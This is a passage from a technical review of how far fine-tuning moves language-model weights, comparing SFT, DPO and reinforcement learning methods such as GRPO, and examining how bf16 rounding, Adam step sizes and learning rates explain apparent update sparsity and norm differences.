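What the answers have in common cancels out, so only their differences affect the weights. This cancellation doesn't happen in SFT. But 7.1 is a gradient norm, not the distance between two checkpoints. Adam divides each gradient by its recent typical size, so a gradient that is consistently ten times smaller produces steps of nearly the same length.

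*Enough is as good as a feast* (2026) tracks the norm of the update during training and finds that it grows more slowly under reinforcement learning than under SFT. The paper attributes this to advantages shrinking as the model improves. Once every answer in a group is correct, all their advantages are zero and the question no longer moves the weights. SFT keeps pushing the model towards the given answer even when the model already does well. This explanation is plausible but probably incomplete, because Adam partly offsets a gradual decline in gradient size. A lower learning rate would also slow the growth, so the result is evidence about the objective only if both methods used the same learning rate.

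### Six training methods on the same answers

*Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) compares six methods of training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same fixed set of answers, which removes the source of the answers as a large difference between methods. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote four answers to each mathematics problem, and a program marked them right or wrong. All six methods used LoRA on the attention matrices, with the same random starting values and a batch size of 32, and the comparison uses the checkpoints after 1,000 steps. The researchers later added online GRPO, in which the model learns from answers it samples itself.

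| Method | How it uses the answers | Learning rate | Cosine with SFT update | Norm of update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | imitates all of them equally | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 2.84 |
| RFT | imitates only the correct ones | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.977 | 2.82 |
| RIFT | weights each answer according to its reward | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.967 | 3.04 |
| DFT | weights each token by the probability the model already gives it | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.572 | – |
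| Offline GRPO | weights each answer by its reward relative to its group | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | about 0.74 | – |
| DPO | contrasts a correct answer with a wrong one | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | about 0.06 | about 0.2 |
| Online GRPO | samples new answers from the model | 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁵ | 0.025 | 0.30 |

SFT, RFT and RIFT produced almost the same weight update. Removing or reweighting the wrong answers hardly changed the update's direction, and the norms differed by less than 8%. These three runs used the same learning rate, so the comparison between them is fair. DFT changed the direction much more, even though it ignores the rewards.

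The close match may partly reflect the data. A DPO pair needs a right and a wrong answer, and there were only about 1,800 pairs, compared with about 75,000 answers for the other methods. If the teacher seldom made mistakes, RFT had little to filter out, so it would resemble SFT.

A cosine of 0.97 between two methods' updates is meaningful only because both started from the same random matrix. LoRA starts with a random matrix that largely fixes which input directions the update responds to, and a new seed changes that matrix. When Nikolich and colleagues repeated the same method with another seed, the two updates had a cosine of only 0.07 to 0.36, depending on the learning rate. The main output direction still agreed, with a cosine of 0.99, and models with weights between those of the two runs performed no worse.

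Offline GRPO shares part of its update with SFT because of how it weights answers. Each answer's weight is its reward minus the group's average reward, plus 0.1. If all four answers are correct, each gets a weight of 1 − 1 + 0.1 = 0.1, and the method imitates them all, as SFT does. If three are correct and one is wrong, the correct answers get 0.35 each and the wrong one gets −0.65, so the model also learns to avoid the wrong answer. The resulting update has a component along the SFT direction that is 74% of its length and another at right angles that is 67% of its length. Because the components are perpendicular, the squares of these shares, rather than the shares themselves, add up to about 1.

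DPO moved the weights in different directions from SFT. In the typical matrix, even the best-aligned output directions of the two updates were 55° apart, compared with 7° for SFT and RFT. The DPO update was also about 13 times shorter and spread over more directions. But DPO ran at a tenth of the learning rate, because training diverged at higher rates. It also used much less varied data. Its 1,000 steps of 32 pairs amounted to about 18 passes through the pairs, while SFT completed less than half a pass through its answers.

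When Nikolich and colleagues raised the SFT learning rate tenfold, the update became about three times as long and its direction changed enough to lower the cosine to 0.55. If DPO responds in the same way, the learning rate accounts for a factor of about 3 in the 13-fold difference and for part of the change in direction, which leaves a factor of about 4 for the objective and the data together. DPO may respond differently, and the researchers leave a comparison at equal rates to later work.

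The DPO model also had the highest GSM8K accuracy of the six, at 93.5% against 87% to 88% for the others. The starting model scored 94.0%, so DPO roughly preserved its accuracy, while the other five methods lowered it.

Online GRPO is the most relevant run for comparing reinforcement learning with SFT. Its update was about 9.5 times shorter than the SFT update and almost exactly at right angles to it. Offline GRPO weights answers similarly, but its update stayed fairly close to SFT's, so much of the change in direction probably comes from training on the model's own answers.

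The difference in length is harder to interpret. Nikolich and colleagues say the two runs used the same learning rate, but they give online GRPO's rate as 10⁻⁶ in one place and 10 × 10⁻⁶ in another. Neither matches the main SFT run's rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ or the two other rates in their SFT tests. Online GRPO also ran for 600 steps instead of 1,000.

If online GRPO's learning rate was 10⁻⁶, SFT's was five times as high, and SFT ran for 1.7 times as many steps. Judging by the SFT tests, a fivefold higher rate lengthens the update about 2.2 times. Even if distance grows in proportion to the number of steps, the two differences explain a factor of about 3.6, which leaves a factor of 2.6 to be explained by the method. If distance also grew in proportion to the learning rate, they would explain a factor of 8.3, leaving almost nothing for the method to explain. If GRPO's rate was instead 10⁻⁵, it moved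 the weights about a tenth as far as SFT did, despite having twice the learning rate. That would be the strongest evidence here that reinforcement learning itself keeps the weights close to where they started.

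## How many individual weights change, and how much of the answer is rounding?

In released models, reinforcement learning and preference tuning leave between a third and nearly all of the stored weights unchanged, while SFT usually changes more than four fifths of them. Much of this difference comes from rounding. During reinforcement learning, nearly every weight moves at nearly every step, but usually by so little that its 16-bit copy stays the same.

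The best-known figures come from *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, in which Mukherjee and colleagues compared released checkpoints from before and after each stage. They counted a weight as unchanged if its two values differed by no more than 0.00001, and they also tried much smaller tolerances. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning or preference tuning, against 6% to 15% after SFT. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from a base model for about 8,000 steps, 86.0% of the weights were unchanged.

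| Trained model | Method | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00001 | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath 7B | GRPO | 68.5% | 68.1% |
| Eurus 2 7B | PRIME | 77.0% | 75.3% |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | PPO | 80.8% | 52.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B | DPO | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| Tülu 3 70B | DPO | 95.2% | 87.6% |
| Mistral 7B | SimPO | 91.4% | 62.6% |
| Eurus 7B | KTO | 96.0% | 71.8% |

KTO and SimPO are relatives of DPO. PRIME is a form of reinforcement learning that also rewards the intermediate steps of an answer. The choice of tolerance hardly matters for DeepSeekMath, but for the PPO model, a smaller tolerance raises the share of weights counted as changed from 19% to 48%.

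### Why a fixed tolerance misses small weights

The bf16 format has 128 values between each power of two and the next, so the gap between neighbouring values doubles every time the weights double in size.

| Size of weight | Gap to the next bf16 value | Is a change of one gap above the 0.00001 tolerance? | Steps of 0.000003 before the stored value changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0015 | 0.0000076 | no | 2 |
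| 0.005 | 0.000031 | yes | 6 |
| 0.01 | 0.000061 | yes | 11 |
| 0.02 | 0.000122 | yes | 21 |
| 0.05 | 0.000244 | yes | 41 |

For weights smaller than about 0.002, adjacent bf16 values are less than 0.00001 apart, so a weight can move to the next value and still count as unchanged. The smaller the weight, the larger the proportion by which it can change without being counted. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a weight that doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002. More than a hundred bf16 values lie between the two numbers, but they count as equal under the fixed tolerance.

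For weights above 0.002 in magnitude, the tolerance makes no difference, because even the smallest change in bf16 exceeds it. When both checkpoints are in bf16, a fixed tolerance can therefore only overstate how many weights stayed the same. How much it overstates depends on how many small weights the model has. Among the models that Mukherjee and colleagues tested, the largest drops, of 24 to 30 percentage points, are all in models built on Mistral 7B, which suggests that Mistral has far more of these small weights than Llama.

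Zhu and colleagues replaced the fixed tolerance with a relative one, counting two weights as equal if they differ by no more than 0.1% of the larger weight. Neighbouring bf16 values always differ by more than 0.39%, so only identical stored values count as equal. By this rule, RLVR left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged and SFT left 0.6% to 18.8%. The lowest RLVR figures, 38.4% and 36.3%, belong to two versions of Nvidia's ProRL, a 1.5B model trained for unusually long on mixed tasks. The highest, 91.7%, belongs to a model built on Qwen3-30B-A3B.

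The gap between RLVR and SFT is still wide under the better rule, but the individual percentages are less certain than they look. In *Sparsity Curse*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the fixed tolerance to two of the same 1.5B checkpoints. They found that 77.4% of DeepScaleR's weights and 70.3% of DeepCoder's were unchanged, whereas Zhu and colleagues found 53.8% and 45.5%.

The tolerance probably explains only a quarter of this disagreement. It can affect only weights below 0.002, and in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a close relative of these models, just 5% of the weights are below 0.0016. That would account for about six percentage points, but the actual differences are 24 and 25. The rest of the gap may arise because some of the files hold 32-bit numbers, in which case neither rule is a simple test of equality. The two groups may also have included different weights. Neither group describes its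 procedure in enough detail to settle the question.

### How a training step disappears

Most reinforcement learning software keeps two copies of the weights. The optimiser updates a 32-bit master copy, and the model computes its answers with a bf16 copy made from it. An update affects the answers only if it changes the bf16 copy.

A weight of about 0.01 is stored in bf16 as 0.0100098, and the neighbouring bf16 values are 0.0099487 and 0.0100708. The stored value changes only when the master weight passes the midpoint between 0.0100098 and a neighbour, which is 0.0000305 away. With Adam, one step is usually about as large as the learning rate, here 0.000003. If the master weight starts at 0.0100098, ten steps in the same direction move it 0.00003, just short of the midpoint. The eleventh step takes it across, and the stored value jumps by the full gap of 0.000061, almost twice as far as the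 master weight has moved.

This example comes from *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026), which puts the number of steps at about 13. That figure relies on a rule of thumb that a change must exceed roughly 1/256 of the weight; the exact spacing gives ten or eleven. Either way, the stored weight stays the same for many steps in a row. At 5 × 10⁻⁵, the SFT learning rate in several of the matched comparisons between SFT and GRPO, a single step would be enough to change it.

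Miahi and Belilovsky measured how many weights changed at each training step in five models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. They trained each model with GRPO on mathematics for 400 steps and repeated the run with four random seeds. At each step, about 99% of the gradients were non-zero, yet about 99% of the bf16 weights did not change. The share of unchanged weights stayed above 98% at every step.

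The sizes of the weights explain most of this. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, a typical step is too small to change the rounded value of a weight larger than about 0.0008, unless the master weight is already close to a rounding midpoint. Between 94.8% and 97.6% of the weights in these models are larger than that. The remaining few percent can change more easily, but often don't because successive gradients partly cancel.

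The 99% is measured over one step and the 36% to 92% of Zhu and colleagues over a whole run, so the figures are not comparable. Changes accumulate slowly. If each step changed a random 1% of the weights, 32 steps would change about 27% of them, but Miahi and Belilovsky found that less than 3% differed over 32 steps. Many of the same weights change repeatedly, and some switch back and forth across the midpoint between two rounded values.

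Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, saw the same repetition in a GRPO run of Qwen3-30B-A3B. By the tenth step, 72% to 77% of the weights that changed had already changed in an earlier step. They also compared how the same run looked in four number formats.

| Format | Values between one power of two and the next | Weights unchanged after one step |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 (32-bit) | about 8.4 million | 0.54% |
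| FP16 (16-bit) | 1,024 | 97.57% |
| bf16 (16-bit) | 128 | 99.39% |
| FP8 (8-bit) | 8 in the usual variant | 99.93% |

These four rows are the most direct evidence that rounding produces the sparsity, because the model, the training and the steps are identical in all of them. Almost every weight changed in the 32-bit master copy, but fewer than one in a hundred changed in the bf16 copy. Hu and colleagues got nearly the same results for bf16 and FP32 with four other training set-ups, including one where the model acts as an agent and one where it generates answers while training continues.

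Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many feed-forward blocks, or experts. Its unchanged weights are spread through matrices that are otherwise changing, not confined to experts that no token reached. Of the expert matrices, 98% had at least one changed weight in each of ten consecutive steps, and only 0.5% had none in all ten.

Sparsity that comes from rounding is still real and useful. The machines that generate answers during reinforcement learning normally run the bf16 copy of the model, in which most weights are unchanged. Miahi and Belilovsky used this to send only the changed values to those machines. For a 7B model, the average upload fell from 14 GB to 108 MB, and the receiving machines could still rebuild the bf16 weights exactly. Hu and colleagues compared a similar method with sending all the weights and found almost identical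 reward curves over 500 steps.

Rounding can also affect an update's rank, the number of independent directions it contains. Mukherjee and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and preference tuning produce updates with 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum rank, and inferred that the few changed weights span almost the whole space available to them. Altaf showed that a matrix of random numbers also scores 99.6% on a similar count. He then simulated the rounding error for OLMo 2 1B and found that only 13% of the directions in the DPO update, and 3% of those in the reinforcement learning update, were stronger than the strongest direction in the simulated error. Much of the high rank of such small updates may therefore come from rounding error.

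### Training only the weights that changed

Mukherjee and colleagues also tested whether the unchanged weights matter to training. They trained a model normally and noted which weights had changed by the end. They then repeated the training from the same starting checkpoint, with the same data and settings, but set the gradient to zero for every weight that had ended the first run unchanged. They did this once with DPO and once with PRIME.

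Within a tolerance of 0.00001, the two models trained with DPO matched on 94.0% of their weights, and the two trained with PRIME matched on 90.5%. With a tolerance of 0.0001, both pairs matched on 100%. The partly frozen models also scored slightly higher on the tests, with an average of 41.9 against 40.3 after DPO, and 72.2 against 69.8 on 500 mathematics problems after PRIME.

These results show that the frozen weights could stay fixed without harming the model, but most of the agreement between the two trained models may have existed before the second run began. The released Tülu 3 8B DPO model shares 81.4% of its weights with its starting checkpoint. If the DPO run in this experiment was similar, the starting checkpoint already agreed with the fully trained model on about 81% of the weights, and training the chosen weights added 13 of the remaining 19 percentage points. For PRIME, the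 same calculation from the released model's 77.0% gives 13.5 of the remaining 23 points.

The 100% figure is even weaker. Shiromani measured a relative norm of 0.084% for Tülu 3's DPO stage. Llama weights are typically between 0.01 and 0.02 in size, so a typical weight moved by around 0.000015. A tolerance of 0.0001 is about seven times as large. The great majority of weights in the starting checkpoint would pass the same test with no training at all.

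Rounding could also explain why freezing these weights does so little. A weight that ends with its original bf16 value probably had that value for most of the run, since small changes to its master copy rarely change the bf16 copy. Freezing it therefore changes few of the numbers the model uses to compute its answers. The experiment would give the same result whether those weights received no updates or updates too small to change their bf16 values.

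The method requires finishing the full run to learn which weights to train, so it saves no training in practice. Zhu and colleagues avoided this by using only the starting model to choose which weights to train. They froze mainly large weights, along with those that contribute most to the strongest directions of each matrix, and trained the remaining 70% or so. Accuracy and KL divergence from the starting model stayed close to those of ordinary training.

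### Is sparsity a property of reinforcement learning?

Mukherjee and colleagues call the sparsity intrinsic to reinforcement learning and attribute it mainly to training on answers that are already likely under the model. They concluded from the saved checkpoints of a PRIME run that 72% of the weights were never updated, 8% received updates that cancelled out, and 20% were updated consistently.

Measurements taken during training indicate that most weights are updated. Miahi and Belilovsky found gradients on about 99% of the weights, and Hu and colleagues found that more than 99% of the 32-bit weights changed at every step. Neither group examined the PRIME run, but their results hold across several algorithms and model families. The weights that looked unchanged in the saved PRIME checkpoints almost certainly moved by amounts too small to appear in bf16.

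Training entirely in 32-bit precision is another test of whether reinforcement learning itself confines its changes to a small set of weights. If it does, the other weights should stay fixed at any precision. Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) tried this and found that the sparsity almost disappeared, a result cited by both Zhu and colleagues and Miahi and Belilovsky. The model's performance did not improve, so the extra visible changes seem to have had little effect on what it could do.

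Altaf produced extremely sparse weight changes without any reinforcement learning. In a first round of fine-tuning runs, he stored the weights in bf16 with no 32-bit master copy, and 77% to 98% of them never changed. When he switched to 32-bit storage, at most 0.001% were unchanged.

The usual set-up keeps a higher-precision master copy of the weights, where steps too small to change the rounded weights accumulate and may show up later. His first set-up has no master copy, so each step starts from the rounded value, and a weight of 0.01 that receives a thousand separate steps of 0.000003 ends exactly where it began. Two training runs with the same objective and learning rate can therefore leave very different shares of weights unchanged because their software stores the weights differently.

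In released models too, the share of weights left unchanged by reinforcement learning overlaps with the share left by other methods, so a high share is typical of reinforcement learning but doesn't prove that it was used. Wu and colleagues found that SFT left 60.4% of the weights unchanged in MiniMath, a 1.5B model, while one form of reinforcement learning left only 46.5% unchanged in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In the attention and feed-forward matrices of OLMo 2 1B, Altaf found that DPO left 39% of the weights unchanged and the reinforcement learning stage left 52% unchanged.

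Reinforcement learning still contributes to the sparsity because it limits the size of the steps. In the experiments of Miahi and Belilovsky, GRPO became unstable at learning rates above about 5 × 10⁻⁶, and below that rate most steps are too small to change a weight stored in bf16. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, the sparsity largely disappeared. The simplest explanation is that reinforcement learning needs small steps, which bf16 tends to round away.

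Zhu and colleagues accept that rounding makes the sparsity visible but argue that it can't be the whole cause. The optimiser works in 32-bit precision, so small steps should add up over a run until they are large enough to survive rounding. They infer that if a weight still has its old value after hundreds of steps, training must consistently tend to move it very little. On their account, the structure of the pretrained model concentrates the larger updates in particular regions, and rounding hides the small updates everywhere else.

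That argument assumes that the steps add up. One of their standard runs makes 1,200 updates at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. A weight of 0.02 has to move 0.000061 before its stored value changes. If all the updates pushed it in the same direction, it would move 0.0012, far more than enough. If their directions were unrelated, it would typically move only √1,200 ≈ 35 step lengths, or 0.000035, so its stored value would usually stay the same even with no bias against moving it. Sehanobish and Lovering found that successive GRPO gradients point in nearly unrelated directions, which makes the second case more realistic.

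The stronger evidence for a bias is that separate runs change many of the same weights. Zhu and colleagues compared five models that different developers had trained from the same 1.5B checkpoint, using different data and algorithms. In one layer's query matrix, on average across pairs of models, 58% of the weights that changed in either model changed in both, compared with 43% expected by chance. Mukherjee and colleagues found a similar pattern in two DPO runs with different seeds. Each run changed about 37% of the weights, and about 60% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other.

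Rounding alone would produce a good deal of this overlap, because a smaller move is enough to change a small weight's stored value, and both runs start with the same small weights. The size of this effect can be estimated by assuming that the weights follow one bell curve, that each run's moves follow another, and that the moves are unrelated to the size of the weights or to the other run. A stored weight changes if its move exceeds half the gap between neighboring stored values, which is roughly proportional to the weight's size. The predicted overlap is about 55% for the five models, against the observed 58%, and about 63% for the two DPO runs, against the observed 60%.

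So most of the overlap, and perhaps all of it in the DPO runs, could come from the sizes of the starting weights. The model is crude, and it doesn't rule out that training also favors certain regions for other reasons. Zhu and colleagues also report that the changed weights form stripes along particular rows and columns, which weight size may or may not explain.

Zhu and colleagues tried to determine why some weights change and others don't by rotating some of the weight matrices in two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base, which changed the individual weights but not the model's outputs. After reinforcement learning, the changed weights in those two layers overlapped with those from an ordinary run no more than expected by chance, while the overlap in the other layers stayed high. Zhu and colleagues regard this as strong causal evidence that the pretrained model's structure steers the updates. But the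 rotation also changes which weights are small, so rounding alone would produce the same result. Separating the two explanations would require comparing the updates in 32-bit precision, where a weight's size no longer determines whether its change is visible.

Verma counts a weight as changed only if it moved by more than 1% of the standard deviation of the weights in its matrix. By this rule, no weight changed in either his full fine-tuning of Qwen3-14B or his LoRA run on Qwen3-32B. He concludes that the update consists of tiny shifts spread across the model rather than changes to a distinct subnetwork.

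The result follows almost directly from how small the updates were. Verma's threshold is about ten times the typical move in the 14B run and more than sixty times the typical move in the LoRA run. With a threshold this high, the result would be zero whether the update was spread out or confined to a fifth of the weights, each moving by five times the average. His conclusion is probably right, but better evidence comes from the 32-bit master copy that Hu and colleagues examined, in which more than 99% of the weights changed at each step.

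## How do learning rate and number of steps set the distance?

With Adam, the learning rate controls how far a weight moves in one step. The distance over a whole run also depends on the number of steps and how consistent their direction is. In some cases, a formula that uses only the learning rate, the schedule and the number of steps predicts the length of a real update to within about 5%. Under this formula, typical settings for SFT and RLVR give very different distances, and the difference is large enough to explain most of the gap between the two in released models.

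### How far Adam moves a weight in one step

Adam keeps two running averages for every weight. If g is the weight's gradient at the current step, the default settings give

m ← 0.9m + 0.1g

v ← 0.999v + 0.001g²

w ← w − η × m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

Here m is an average of recent gradients, v is an average of their squares, and η is the learning rate. The hats mark a correction for the start of training, when both averages are still too close to zero. The constant ε, usually 0.00000001, prevents division by zero.

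Suppose the gradient is 0.5 at every step. Then m is 0.5 and √v is also 0.5, so the weight moves by exactly η. If the gradient is 0.0005 at every step, m and √v are both a thousand times smaller and the weight still moves by η. The size of the gradient cancels out unless it is so small that ε matters. Miahi and Belilovsky give the example of a gradient of 10⁻¹², which moves a weight by only a ten-thousandth of the learning rate.

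What does affect the step is how the gradient changes over time.

| Gradient history of one weight | Size of the step |
|---|---|
| the same value every time, large or small | η |
| random and unrelated from step to step | typically 0.23η |
| alternating between +g and −g | 0.05η |
| almost zero for 100,000 steps, then large for 12 | 6.57η |

The last row is an extreme case that Miahi and Belilovsky constructed to see how large a step could get. The step is large because m adjusts to a sudden change within about ten steps, while v takes hundreds.

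They also proved that no gradient history can produce a step larger than 10η at the default settings. After many steps, the newest gradient has a weight of 0.1 in m and 0.001 in v, which is a hundredth as much. For every older gradient, the weight in v is more than a hundredth of the weight in m. So v is at least a hundredth of the average of g² taken with m's weights. That average is never smaller than m², so v ≥ m²/100 and m/√v can't exceed 10. A tighter calculation lowers the limit on the step to 7.27η.

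Many developers use 0.95 instead of 0.999, as in OLMo 2, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-R1. The same argument then gives a maximum of 1.41η. Miahi and Belilovsky expect steps in real training to be about η or smaller, but they have not measured the ratio m̂/√v̂ during a run.

### Two limits for a whole run

If a weight's gradient has the same sign and size throughout a run of T steps, the weight moves by the learning rate η at each step and ends up ηT from where it started.

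If the gradients are unrelated, most of the movement cancels. A tenth of each gradient enters m at once, then 0.09 of it at the next step, then 0.081, and so on. These shares add up to 1, so each gradient eventually pushes the weight by about η. The squares of unrelated pushes add up, which puts the weight about η√T from its start after T steps. The individual steps are only about 0.23η long, but neighbouring steps share most of their gradients and therefore tend to point the same way, which makes up for their shorter length.

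The limits differ by a factor of √T, so the amount of agreement matters more the longer training lasts. Over the 400 steps of Miahi and Belilovsky's GRPO runs, the factor is 20.

For a whole model with N weights, the Frobenius norm of the update is √N times the typical movement of one weight. In many runs, the learning rate also falls during training. With a cosine schedule, which starts at the full rate and falls smoothly to zero, the average rate is 0.5η and the root-mean-square rate is 0.61η, so the limits become 0.5ηT and 0.61η√T.

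### Testing the estimate on real training runs

Altaf published the settings and update norms of his fine-tuning runs. These can be used to test the second limit, although he does not do so himself. Most runs used a learning rate of 0.00002 and a cosine schedule with a short warm-up. The norms cover about 358 million attention and feed-forward weights in Qwen2.5-0.5B and 315 million in SmolLM2-360M.

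For SFT on the Qwen model, the calculation is

0.61 × 0.00002 × √1,840 × √358,000,000 ≈ 9.9

and the measured norm was 10.4. The predictions below all assume unrelated gradients.

| Model | Training | Steps | Predicted norm | Measured norm | Measured / predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | SFT | 1,840 | 9.9 | 10.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | DPO | 570 | 1.38 | 1.37 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Python code | 680 | 6.0 | 6.3 | 1.0 |
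| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Python code, longer run | 1,820 | 9.9 | 10.1 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Wikipedia | 1,910 | 10.1 | 12.1 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Wikipedia, words shuffled | 1,920 | 10.1 | 12.3 | 1.2 |
| SmolLM2-360M | SFT | 1,840 | 9.3 | 14.9 | 1.6 |
| SmolLM2-360M | Python code | 720 | 5.8 | 8.8 | 1.5 |
| SmolLM2-360M | Python code, longer run | 1,800 | 9.2 | 14.6 | 1.6 |
| SmolLM2-360M | Wikipedia | 2,080 | 9.9 | 17.4 | 1.8 |
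| SmolLM2-360M | Wikipedia, words shuffled | 2,090 | 9.9 | 20.8 | 2.1 |

The DPO run used a quarter of the SFT learning rate. The predicted distance for it assumes the same cosine schedule as SFT. Altaf implies this by not including the schedule in his list of settings changed for DPO, but he does not state it. With a constant rate, the prediction would have been 2.26, far above the measured 1.37.

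On the Qwen model, four of the six predictions are within 5% of the measured norm. If the gradients had pointed in the same direction at every step, the SFT update would have had a norm of about 350 and the DPO update about 27. The actual norms were 3% and 5% of those values, so nearly all of the movement cancelled out.

The estimate also explains why Altaf's SFT update was 7.6 times as long as his DPO update. SFT used four times the learning rate and 3.2 times as many steps, which gives a predicted ratio of 4 × √3.2 ≈ 7.2, leaving very little of the difference to attribute to the training objective.

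In Altaf's code runs, the norm of the update followed the number of steps rather than the number of tokens. He first trained on as many tokens of code as of instructions, but Python files are long, so the code fit into fewer batches with more tokens in each. The Qwen code run took 680 steps and its update had a norm of 6.3, compared with 1,840 steps and a norm of 10.4 for SFT. When he trained on code for nearly as many steps as SFT, and therefore on far more tokens, the norm rose to 10.1.

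### Why SmolLM2 moved farther than predicted

The estimate is clearly too low for SmolLM2. Its updates were 1.5 to 2.1 times as long as unrelated gradients would make them, which suggests that the gradients were partly aligned. Fully aligned gradients would have given an SFT norm of over 300, so the measured 14.9 is still much closer to the lower limit.

The two code runs make it unlikely that a small, steady push throughout training explains the excess over the prediction. Steady pushes add up in proportion to T, so they should matter more in a longer run. A push strong enough to explain the norm of 8.8 after 720 steps would have produced a norm of about 19 after 1,800 steps. The measured norm was 14.6, and the excess hardly changed between the two runs.

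The results fit better with gradients that agree over short stretches. If gradients agreed within blocks of two or three steps and the blocks were unrelated to one another, the update would be about √2.5 ≈ 1.6 times as long as if every step were unrelated, at any run length. However, the longer run also used 2.5 times as much code, so the comparison is not conclusive.

The shape of the updates also suggests that many steps pushed the weights in similar directions. On SmolLM2, the run on shuffled words exceeded its prediction the most and also had the most concentrated update. On average, 21% of each matrix's squared update length lay in a single direction, compared with 8% for SFT and 0.5% for random noise. It is unclear why gradients align more in one small model than in another.

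### Training on labels that teach nothing

Altaf repeated his DPO run after swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a random half of the 10,000 pairs. The prompts, answers, learning rate and number of steps stayed the same, but the pairs no longer contained any overall preference.

| DPO run | Preferred answer chosen on held-out pairs | Norm of update |
|---|---|---|
| real labels | 65% | 1.37 |
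| real labels, second seed and data sample | 74% | 1.37 |
| half the labels swapped | 51% | 1.37 |

The model trained on swapped labels did no better than guessing, but it moved exactly as far as the other two. A distance of 1.37 is therefore almost no evidence of whether the model learned the preferences. It mainly reflects a learning rate of 0.000005 and 570 steps.

The preferences seem to have had a small effect on the direction of the update, but not on its length. The updates from the two runs with real labels had a cosine of 0.084, while those from the second real run and the swapped run had a cosine of 0.001. The first real run and the swapped run had a cosine of 0.040, but some similarity was expected because they used the same pairs, half of them with the same labels.

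This control covers one small model with rather weak preference learning, but the runs on shuffled text support the same conclusion. Scrambling the words in each Wikipedia article leaves a model little to learn beyond which words are common. On the Qwen model, the training loss stayed at 5.4, compared with 2.2 for ordinary Wikipedia text. Yet the shuffled text produced the longest update on both models.

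### Typical settings for SFT and RLVR

The two limits also indicate what distances to expect from ordinary training settings. The table below uses constant learning rates and a typical weight of 0.02, a round figure close to the values Miahi and Belilovsky measured in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Each cell gives the relative norm first for unrelated gradients, then for gradients that agree completely.

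| Learning rate | 100 updates | 1,000 updates | 10,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001, common in RLVR | 0.05% / 0.5% | 0.16% / 5% | 0.5% / 50% |
| 0.000005, near the limit for stable GRPO | 0.25% / 2.5% | 0.8% / 25% | 2.5% / 250% |
| 0.00002, Altaf's rate for SFT | 1% / 10% | 3.2% / 100% | 10% / 1,000% |

The very large values for complete agreement are not realistic, since no run could keep pushing every weight the same way for that long.

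The released RLVR stages that Shiromani measured moved the weights by 0.053% to 0.151%, about as far as 100 to 1,000 updates would at a learning rate of 0.000001 if the gradients were unrelated. The released SFT stages moved the weights by 10% to 16%, which would take about 10,000 to 26,000 updates at a constant learning rate of 0.00002, or fewer if the gradients partly agreed. These estimates are illustrations, not reconstructions of how Ai2 or anyone else trained a particular model, but they show that a hundredfold gap between SFT and RLVR can arise without any special property of reinforcement learning.

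The same reasoning applies to the comparisons of SFT and GRPO on matched data, where the SFT learning rate was often 50 times as high. With that ratio and equal numbers of steps, SFT would move the weights 50 times as far as GRPO under both limits. A smaller ratio of distances would mean that GRPO moved the weights farther per unit of learning rate than SFT did.

But distance is not always proportional to the learning rate. When Nikolich and colleagues raised their SFT rate tenfold, the update became only about three times as long. The simple formula does not apply directly to their LoRA runs. A run with a higher rate may also fit its data sooner, after which its gradients cancel each other more.

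### Why reinforcement learning uses small steps

GRPO became unstable at learning rates above about 0.000005 in Miahi and Belilovsky's runs, so a developer could not move the weights farther with reinforcement learning just by raising the learning rate to the level used for SFT. At a learning rate of 0.000005, 1,000 updates with unrelated gradients would move the weights by less than 1% of their size.

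*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (Lian, 2025) reports a milder form of the same trade-off. Lian trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with PPO on an arithmetic game and tested it on GSM8K. With a learning rate above 0.000001, accuracy improved faster and reached a higher level, but it fluctuated more between checkpoints. The model also became confident in its answers sooner and explored fewer alternatives.

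The stability limit varies between set-ups. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, ran GRPO on a 1.5B model at learning rates of 0.000001, 0.000003 and 0.00001. The highest rate made training less stable and lowered accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems by roughly 30%, but the run did not collapse. Rajani and colleagues used the same rate on another model, and the reward collapsed.

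Miahi and Belilovsky also saw the effect of the learning rate within single runs. They raised it steadily from zero to 0.000003 over the first 20 steps. The share of bf16 weights that each step left unchanged started near 100%, fell to about 98% as the rate reached its full value, and then recovered to between 99% and 99.5%. Longer steps would explain the initial fall. They attribute the recovery to v catching up with m, which shortens the steps again although the learning rate is now constant.

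### Do weights follow straight lines during RLVR?

If successive RLVR gradients were unrelated, each weight would follow a random walk and the distance would grow as the square root of the number of steps. Several results suggest that the weights also drift steadily, which would make the distance grow faster.

Wang and colleagues fitted a straight line to each weight's path across checkpoints from throughout RLVR training. They measured the fit with R², the share of the path's variation that the line accounts for. Across twelve runs, with models from 1.5 to 32 billion weights and three reinforcement learning algorithms, the median R² was between 0.73 and 0.87. In every run, at least 70% of the weights they analysed had an R² above 0.7. For an SFT run, the median was 0.43.

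| Run | Learning rate | Median R² | Weights with R² above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, GRPO | 0.000001 | 0.845 | 79% |
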